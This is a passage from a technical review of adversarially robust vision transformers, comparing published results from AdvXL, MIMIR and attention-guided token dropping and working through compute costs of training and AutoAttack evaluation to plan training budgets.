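AdvXL's large lead over earlier models comes mainly from more data, longer training and bigger networks, which the low resolution makes feasible. The table compares pairs of runs from the paper, again under 20-step PGD and before any 336-pixel stage. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, and LAION-400M has 400 million captioned ones.

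| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 52.5 → 54.7 | +2.2 |
| ViT-L/16 → ViT-H/14, ImageNet only | 54.7 → 54.9 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-21K added, same number of training images processed (ViT-L/16) | 54.7 → 56.1 | +1.4 |
| First stage lengthened from 256 to 789 million images (ViT-L/16) | 56.1 → 58.3 | +2.2 |
| ViT-L/16 at 112 pixels → ViT-H/14 at 84, ImageNet-21K | 58.3 → 60.5 | +2.2 |
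| 789 million images from ImageNet-21K → 2.56 billion from LAION-400M (ViT-L/16) | 58.3 → 62.2 | +3.9 |
| 789 million images from ImageNet-21K → 5.12 billion from DataComp-1B (ViT-H/14) | 60.5 → 68.2 | +7.7 |

Only three of these gains come from changing a single factor: moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, adding ImageNet-21K data, and lengthening the first stage. The ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 runs differ in patch size and number of attack steps as well as model size. The two largest gains come from using new data and a longer schedule together.

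On ImageNet alone, the ViT-H/14 needed more than three times the compute of the ViT-L/16 to gain 0.2 points. A team that has only ImageNet can therefore use this schedule to save compute, but it will lose about 2 points and shouldn't expect to reach 70%.

The schedule also limits the choice of architecture. Swin normally shrinks the image by a factor of 32 and computes attention in 7 × 7 windows. A 112-pixel input leaves a 3 × 3 grid in the last stage, which is smaller than one window, and Wang and colleagues could not train Swin effectively this way. They could train ConvNeXt, and the ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than the ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. With LAION-400M added, however, the ConvNeXt-L was 3.7 points less robust than the ViT-L/16.

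### Masked pre-training

Dropping patches hurt robustness in Wang and colleagues' ablation, where the network had to classify images from the patches that remained. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, drop 75% of the patches in a first stage that has no classification task. It works as follows for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches:

1. Choose 49 of the 196 patches at random and pass only those to the ViT.
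2. Let a small two-layer network, the decoder, reconstruct the whole image from the ViT's output.
3. Attack the 49 patches with one gradient step, within 8/255, to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.
4. Train the ViT and the decoder to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked patches. An extra term in the loss penalises the ViT for keeping information about the attacked input, so that it discards the perturbation.

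After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, add a classification layer and adversarially fine-tune the ViT at 4/255 on all 196 patches. The table compares their results under AutoAttack with the best earlier results they cite for the same architectures.

| Model | Earlier result | With MIMIR |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| ViT-B | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 48.1 | 48.4 |
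| ViT-B + ConvStem | 54.7 | 54.0 |
| Swin-L | 59.6 | 59.7 |

MIMIR helps the plain ViTs but makes little difference to the others. Pre-training the ConvStem as well brought the ViT-B to 55.1%, only 0.4 points above the earlier result. Even the 4-point gain for the plain ViT-B depends on the choice of baseline. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, which the comparison leaves out, had already reached 53.5% with a plain ViT-B. Measured against that result, the gain is 0.8 points, which is within the error.

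The ViT-S gains much more under ℓ2, rising from 37.5% to 49.1%, nearly as much as it gains from a ConvStem. Either better pre-training or a different first layer therefore seems to fix the plain ViT-S's weakness under ℓ2.

In an ablation on the ViT-S, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned with a one-step attack for 100 epochs and varied only the pre-training:

| Pre-training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
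| None | 31.4 |
| Ordinary classification on clean images | 33.7 |
| Masked reconstruction of clean images | 35.6 |
| MIMIR | 37.2 |

Masked reconstruction without any attack gave 4.2 points of the 5.8-point gain. Changes to the fine-tuning had a larger effect. Using a two-step Auto-PGD attack and training for 300 epochs instead of 100 raised the MIMIR model from 37.2% to 46.1%.

On four A6000 GPUs, 800 epochs of MIMIR pre-training took 113 hours for a ViT-B, as long as 300 epochs of one-step adversarial training and a quarter as long as 10-step training. Fine-tuning takes additional time, so masked pre-training mainly saves compute when several fine-tuned models share the same starting weights.

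Xu and colleagues also trained a ViT-S three times on each dataset. Across the ImageNet runs, the standard deviation of robust accuracy under PGD was 0.08 points, far below the sampling error of a 5,000-image test. This is one of the few published estimates of how much robust accuracy varies between training runs.

#### A patch-size sweep on CIFAR-10

The MIMIR paper also compares patch sizes for an adversarially trained ViT-S at a fixed 32-pixel input. Such comparisons are hard to find elsewhere.

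| P | N | Patches left after dropping 75% | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Pre-training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 88.1 | 56.6 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 84.4 | 51.1 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 77.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 |

Smaller patches perform clearly better here, with gaps many times larger than the sampling error on 10,000 test images. The masking makes the comparison harsher for large patches, because at P = 8 the network has to reconstruct an image from four patches. That model also has only 16 tokens, far fewer than the 49 in a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. The sweep supports P = 2 over P = 4 on CIFAR-10, but provides little evidence on P = 16 against P = 8 at 224 pixels.

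### Dropping tokens during adversarial training

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, drop tokens layer by layer during training. Their method, AGAT, adds up how much attention each token receives from the others in a layer and passes only the top 90% to the next layer. The last of 12 layers processes about 31% of the tokens, and the whole model needs over 40% fewer FLOPs. AGAT never drops the class token, and the model uses every token at test time.

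The models were trained for 300 epochs at 224 pixels with a one-step attack and tested with 100-step PGD at 4/255. The comparison method randomly drops 40% of the patches before the first layer.

| Model | Tokens dropped | Training hours | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | none | 47 | 66.9 | 33.8 |
| ViT-S | at random | 33 | 60.2 | 28.9 |
| ViT-S | by attention | 32 | 66.1 | 33.4 |
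| ViT-B | none | 86 | 65.2 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B | at random | 55 | 61.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-B | by attention | 56 | 67.9 | 34.8 |

Attention-guided token dropping cuts training time by about a third and leaves robust accuracy roughly unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that the dropped tokens mostly cover background, so the gradient used in the attack is nearly intact. Robust accuracy starts to fall when computation is reduced by 60%, by 0.5 points for ViT-B and 3.1 points for the much smaller ViT-Tiny.

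The baselines are weak by current standards. Singh and colleagues' ViT-S scores about 10 points higher, even under the stronger AutoAttack. One-step training was also unstable without token dropping, and accuracy occasionally collapsed to zero in repeated runs. Dropping made training more stable, which may explain the ViT-B's 1.4-point gain. A recipe with two or three attack steps might not benefit in the same way, so AGAT needs testing on one before anyone relies on it. Wu and colleagues didn't report a full AutoAttack score, but they ran Square Attack and both versions of Auto-PGD separately and found similar gaps between the methods.

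Methods that merge similar tokens instead of dropping them are now common for ordinary ViTs. *AdaMerge* (2026), for example, speeds up a trained model without further training. We know of no work that merges tokens during adversarial training. Merging at test time would also make robustness harder to measure, because the choice of which tokens to merge changes in jumps as the image changes. Gradients do not capture those jumps, so robust accuracy measured with a standard attack could be too high.

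### Settings of the strongest ImageNet models

The table lists strong results under AutoAttack at 4/255, as Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report them.

| Model | First patch | Training resolution | Images beyond ImageNet | Clean | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 14 | 84 → 224 → 336 | DataComp-1B | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | 14 | 84 → 224 → 336 | DataComp-1B | 83.9 | 69.8 |
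| Swin-L, MIMIR | 4 | 224 | none | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| Swin-L | 4 | 224 | none | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 4 | 224 | none | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| ViT-B + ConvStem, MIMIR | 16 | 224 | none | 76.3 | 55.1 |
| ViT-B, MIMIR | 16 | 224 | none | 76.3 | 54.3 |

The best models trained without extra data start from 4-pixel patches, but they are also larger than the ViT-Bs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L were still among the 24 highest-ranked ℓ∞ models for ImageNet in February 2025, along with their Base versions and three models built on their weights.

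AdvXL set the record in 2024, but later entries may have passed it. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the current record, which is best reported with the patch size, test resolution and training data.

### Planning a schedule

For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, a first stage at 160 pixels halves that stage's compute and lowers robust accuracy by about 0.6 points. A first stage at 112 pixels, or 49 tokens, lowers it by about 2 points. The drop grows quickly at smaller sizes, so 49 tokens is a sensible minimum without web-scale data. One attack step is enough in the first stage if training stays stable. If robust accuracy suddenly collapses, the usual remedy is to add a second step, which is how Xu and colleagues fixed a collapse during fine-tuning.

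The full-resolution stage should keep two or three attack steps and last at least 20 epochs. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning in their ablation as 20 epochs, although the image counts for what seems to be the same run imply 30. Robust accuracy at the end of the low-resolution stage poorly predicts the final result, so schedules should be compared only after fine-tuning.

A team that has enough compute to run a ViT-H/14 or ViT-g/14 can skip the first stage, because Wang and colleagues have released the weights of both models.

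## Counting the compute cost and choosing where to spend it

A ViT-B/16 with 224-pixel inputs needs about 17.6 billion operations for one forward pass. This number is calculated from the layer shapes, and the same calculation gives the compute needed for a smaller patch, a larger image or another attack step.

### One transformer block

Compute can be counted in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication plus one addition to a running sum. If there are N tokens of D numbers each, multiplying one token by a D × D matrix takes D² multiply-adds.

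1. Three matrices turn each token into its query, key and value, for 3ND².
2. Comparing every query with every key takes N²D. The heads divide the D entries among themselves, so their number does not matter.
3. Summing the values with the attention weights takes another N²D.
4. An output matrix mixes the results of the heads, for ND².
5. The small network widens each token to 4D entries and narrows it again, for 8ND².

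One block therefore costs

12ND² + 2N²D

A ViT-B/16 has N = 197, including the class token, and D = 768. The formula's two terms are then 1.394 billion and 0.060 billion per block, which gives 17.45 billion for 12 blocks. The patch embedding adds 0.12 billion, for a total of 17.56 billion. Singh and colleagues list 17.58 billion. The formula leaves out the normalisation layers, which can account for the difference.

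The 12D² in the first term is also the number of weights in a block, because the network uses each weight once per token. So the number of multiply-adds in a forward pass is roughly the number of weights times the number of tokens.

The second term exceeds the first only when N is greater than 6D, which is 4,608 tokens for a Base model, or an input of about 1,090 pixels per side for a ViT-B/16. At ordinary sizes the cost is close to linear in N, as the table shows for a ViT-B.

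| R | P | N | Billion multiply-adds | Relative to ViT-B/16 at 224 | Share from the N² term | Attention maps per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 32 | 49 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.7 MB |
| 224 | 16 | 196 | 17.6 | 1.00 | 4% | 11 MB |
| 256 | 16 | 256 | 23.2 | 1.32 | 5% | 19 MB |
| 288 | 16 | 324 | 29.7 | 1.69 | 7% | 30 MB |
| 224 | 8 | 784 | 78.1 | 4.45 | 15% | 177 MB |
| 224 | 4 | 3,136 | 448 | 25.5 | 40% | 2,834 MB |

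The last column is the memory for all attention weights in 16-bit precision. A standard implementation stores these weights for the backward pass, for 12 heads in each of 12 layers, and their memory grows with N². Singh and colleagues trained their ViT-Bs with batches of 864 images on eight 40 GB GPUs, or 108 images per GPU. The attention weights for those 108 images take 1.2 GB at P = 16 and 19 GB at P = 8, which is nearly half of the GPU's memory before counting anything else.

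Some attention implementations avoid this by recomputing the weights in pieces, and a smaller batch also lowers peak memory use. Adding attack steps doesn't raise the peak, because each step frees its memory before the next begins.

### Published operation counts

Operation counts from different papers are not always comparable. For a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues give 38.81 billion operations, while *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 77.6 billion. The counts differ by a factor of two almost certainly because Wu and colleagues count a multiply-add as one operation and the other paper counts it as two.

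In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, Wu and colleagues list 21.85 billion operations for the ViT-B/2, but the formula gives 23.05 billion for its 257 tokens. The first term alone gives 21.83 billion, so their counting tool probably missed the attention products. The undercount is 5% here but would be 15% for a ViT-B/8 on ImageNet, and it always favors the model with more tokens.

### One adversarial training image

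Training with k attack steps takes k + 1 forward-backward passes per image in each epoch, k to build the perturbation and one to update the weights. Singh and colleagues use this count to compare schedules, so 50 epochs with two steps come to 150 passes per training image.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count more finely. An attack step needs gradients for the image only, so its backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass. The weight update needs gradients for the weights too, and its backward pass costs about twice as much. In units of one forward pass, the total is

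2k + 3

or 7 for two steps, compared with 3 for ordinary training. Going from two steps to three costs 33% more by the simple rule and 29% more by the finer one. TRADES adds extra passes on the clean image, which brings the 10-step training common on CIFAR-10 to about 27 forward passes per image, nine times the cost of ordinary training.

Changing P or R multiplies the compute for each of these passes by the same factor. A ViT-B/8 therefore takes 4.45 times as much compute as a ViT-B/16 at any given number of attack steps.

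### One budget

The baseline is one training run of a plain ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, with 50 epochs on ImageNet and two attack steps. Singh and colleagues got 50.0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ from this run. The table shows how changes to the run affect its compute, measured as a multiple of the baseline. The gains come from different experiments, so they can't be added together.

| Change | Training cost | Cost per prediction | ℓ∞ gain (points) | Evidence |
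|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvStem | 1.36 | 1.02 | +2.6 | Measured |
| Test at 256 pixels | 1 | 1.32 | +1.1 | Measured with ConvStem, 250 epochs |
| Test at 288 pixels | 1 | 1.69 | No better than 256 | Measured with a light attack |
| Train and test at 256 pixels | 1.32 | 1.32 | Unknown | None |
| P = 8 | 4.45 | 4.45 | Unknown | None |
| 250 epochs instead of 50 | 5 | 1 | +2.1 | Measured with ConvStem |
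| Third attack step | 1.33 | 1 | +0.1 to +0.7 | Measured on ConvNeXt |
| ViT-L/16 instead of ViT-B/16 | 3.5 | 3.5 | +2.2 | Measured with PGD, low-resolution first stage |
| ImageNet-21K added, same number of training images processed | 1 | 1 | +1.4 | Measured with PGD on ViT-L/16 |

The ConvStem adds only 2% to the compute of each pass, but no ready-made weights exist for it. Most of the 36% increase in training compute comes from the 50 epochs of clean training that Singh and colleagues gave the larger models, which add 50 passes per image to the 150 of adversarial training. The ConvStem still gives the best return on compute of the model changes in the table, and prediction takes only slightly more compute than before.

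The gain from P = 8 is the most important unknown. Training a ViT-B/8 for 50 epochs takes as much compute as training a ViT-B/16 for about 220 epochs, which should add around 2 points, judging by the 250-epoch run. The ViT-B/8 would have to gain more than that to justify its training compute, and each prediction would still take 4.45 times as many operations as with a ViT-B/16. A ViT-L/16 needs less compute than a ViT-B/8 for both training and prediction, at 61.6 billion operations against 78.1 billion, and there is at least some evidence for its gain.

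In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Xu and colleagues, reducing the ViT-S patch size from P = 4 to P = 2 gained 5.5 points but took about 4.3 times the operations. The sweep provides little evidence about P = 8 on ImageNet.

### More epochs, more steps or a wider model

The ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem has the most complete record of what extra passes buy.

| Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | ℓ∞ robust accuracy |
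|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5 |
| 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5 |
| 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2 |

Using twelve times the compute raises robust accuracy by 3.8 points, but the training recipe can matter as much. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal's ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% with 220 passes per image, while Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, with the same PatchStem, reached 46.5% with 150.

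The third step is hard to justify on current evidence. It added 0.7 points to the ConvNeXt-T and 0.14 to a ConvNeXt-B. When Wang and colleagues used three steps instead of two in the fine-tuning stage of a ViT-B/16, accuracy under PGD rose from 52.3% to 52.5%. None of these gains is clearly larger than the sampling error.

Increasing model size is a better use of compute, at least up to ViT-B. The table compares the ViT + ConvStem models that Singh and colleagues trained, with compute given as a multiple of the baseline run and clean training excluded.

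| Model | Epochs | Training cost | Cost per prediction | ℓ∞ robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 44.0 |
| ViT-M | 50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 48.8 |
| ViT-B | 50 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 52.6 |
| ViT-S | 300 | 1.70 | 0.28 | 48.1 |
| ViT-B | 250 | 5.10 | 1.02 | 54.7 |

The ViT-B trained for 50 epochs is 4.5 points more robust than the ViT-S trained for 300, and took 40% less compute to train. Part of the gap may come from the clean starting weights, which differ between the two sizes. Even so, it would be odd to train a ViT-S for 300 epochs on ImageNet unless predictions have to use little compute.

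Extra data helps only if the adversarial training uses it. When Singh and colleagues started a ViT-B from clean ImageNet-21K weights, its robust accuracy was 0.4 points lower than with ImageNet weights, a difference within the error. The 1.4-point gain in the budget table came from adversarial training on the extra images.

Two studies of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 reach rather different conclusions about how much compute improves robustness. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 models and fitted a curve to the best robust accuracy at each compute level. This accuracy grows as FLOPs to the power 0.01, so doubling the compute adds about 0.4 percentage points to a model at 60%. They used at most one million synthetic images, which may have limited the accuracy of the larger models.

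Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 500 million synthetic images and concluded that earlier work had used its compute inefficiently. The previous best model had 267 million weights, too many for the number of images it was trained on. With a similar training budget, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. They found that with good synthetic data, model size and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. They haven't tested this on ViTs or on ImageNet, but the ViT-H/14 that gained almost nothing until Wang and colleagues added data fits the same pattern.

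### Training once and predicting many times

By the finer count, the baseline run uses as much compute as 448 million predictions (64 million training images times 7 forward passes). A research model may never make that many predictions, but a content filter on a large website could pass that number in days. From then on, the compute per prediction matters more than the training compute.

Two of the options that need less compute are training for 200 more epochs and testing at 256 pixels instead of 224. The extra training takes about 1.8 billion forward passes, once. Testing at 256 pixels adds nothing to training but adds 0.32 forward passes to every prediction, so it uses more compute than the extra training after about 5.6 billion predictions. The higher test resolution makes sense for a model with modest traffic but not for one with heavy traffic.

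If predictions use most of the compute, it makes sense to train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal if only training compute mattered. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from their fitted curves that using a model half the most efficient size raises the training compute needed to reach the same loss by only about 10%.

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues ran 10.34 training iterations per second with a ViT-B/2 and 3.18 with a ViT-L/2, a ratio of 3.25 (the formula gives 3.5). Training the ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs therefore takes slightly less time than training the ViT-L/2 for 2,000. The ViT-B/2 reached 72.52% and the ViT-L/2 72.17%, a difference within the sampling error, but the ViT-B/2 needs less than a third of the operations for each prediction.

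### The cost of AutoAttack

An image that survives all four attacks takes the most compute to evaluate. The table uses Croce and Hein's settings and counts each backward pass as one forward pass. The FAB count assumes two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, as given in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

| Attack | Iterations | Forward passes per iteration | Total |
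|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, nine target classes | 900 | 2 | 1,800 |
| FAB, nine target classes | 900 | 3 | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| All four | | | 9,700 |

Once an attack succeeds on an image, later attacks skip that image, so a more robust model takes more compute to test. For the baseline ViT-B/16, about 2,500 of the 5,000 test images are still classified correctly after the ℓ∞ attacks, and the evaluation takes roughly 25 million forward passes, or 6% of the training run. Testing under all three norms would take about 15% if ℓ2 and ℓ1 need the same number of iterations.

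In a resolution search, running the full AutoAttack under ℓ∞ at 224, 256, 288 and 320 pixels would take about a third as much compute as the baseline training run. The light attack that Singh and colleagues use for their curves needs at most 240 forward passes per image, 40 times fewer than the full suite, so it makes sense to use it for everything except the final comparison.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces compute in three other ways. It leaves out FAB, runs the attack for 40 steps instead of 100, and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images. FAB is 28% of the count for a surviving image, and skipping it is fairly safe if the other attacks find nearly every failure. Using only 2,500 images does more harm, because it doubles the standard error at 55% robust accuracy from 0.5 to 1.0 point.

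*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) instead runs a fast attack before the other four and reports a speed-up of up to two times. The paper identifies targeted Auto-PGD as the bottleneck, but its counts are for attacks that eventually fooled the model on every image. The speed-up should be smaller for a robust model, because images that withstand every attack still go through the whole suite.

### A decision order for three budgets

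All budgets below are in units of the baseline run, and each should keep 10 to 15% back for evaluation.

#### Up to one run

1. Look for released robust weights first and fine-tune them. Singh and colleagues took models trained at 4/255 and fine-tuned them to 8/255 in 25 epochs, which is half a run for a ViT-B. Their ViT-S with a ConvStem reached 28.2% at the larger radius, against 25.0% for a similar-sized XCiT trained there from scratch.
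2. If no released model fits, keep P = 16, R = 224 and two attack steps, start from good clean weights, and train the largest model that the budget allows for 50 epochs. A plain ViT-B takes the whole unit and reaches 50.0%. A ViT-M with a ConvStem takes about 0.64 with its clean training and reaches 48.8%.
3. If even that is too much, shorten the attack before shrinking the model. One step instead of two cost the ConvNeXt-T 1.1 points and saved a third of the compute. A first stage at 160 pixels is the other reasonable saving.
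4. Try 256 pixels at test time with the light attack, and keep it only if the gain holds up.

#### Between one and ten runs

1. Buy the ConvStem and its clean training for a ViT-B, at 1.36 runs.
2. Extend adversarial training towards 250 epochs, which brings the total to about 5.4 runs.
3. Choose the test resolution, bearing in mind how many predictions the model will make.
4. Spend on a third attack step only if compute is left over.

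P = 8 does not belong in this range, because a single 50-epoch run would use most of the compute budget on an unmeasured gain.

#### More than ten runs

1. Scale the data and the model together, with a low-resolution first stage. By the pass count, the ViT-L/16 that Wang and colleagues trained with ImageNet-21K took about 10 baseline runs and reached 58.3% under PGD. The one with LAION-400M took about 26 and reached 62.2%.
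2. Check whether their released ViT-H/14 already does the job before training anything of that size, since it took about 117 runs.
3. Test P = 8 with a direct comparison. Training a ViT-B/8 and a ViT-L/16 for 50 epochs each, with the same recipe, costs about 8 runs. If the ViT-B/8 does not win clearly, the larger model with 16-pixel patches is the better use of the money.
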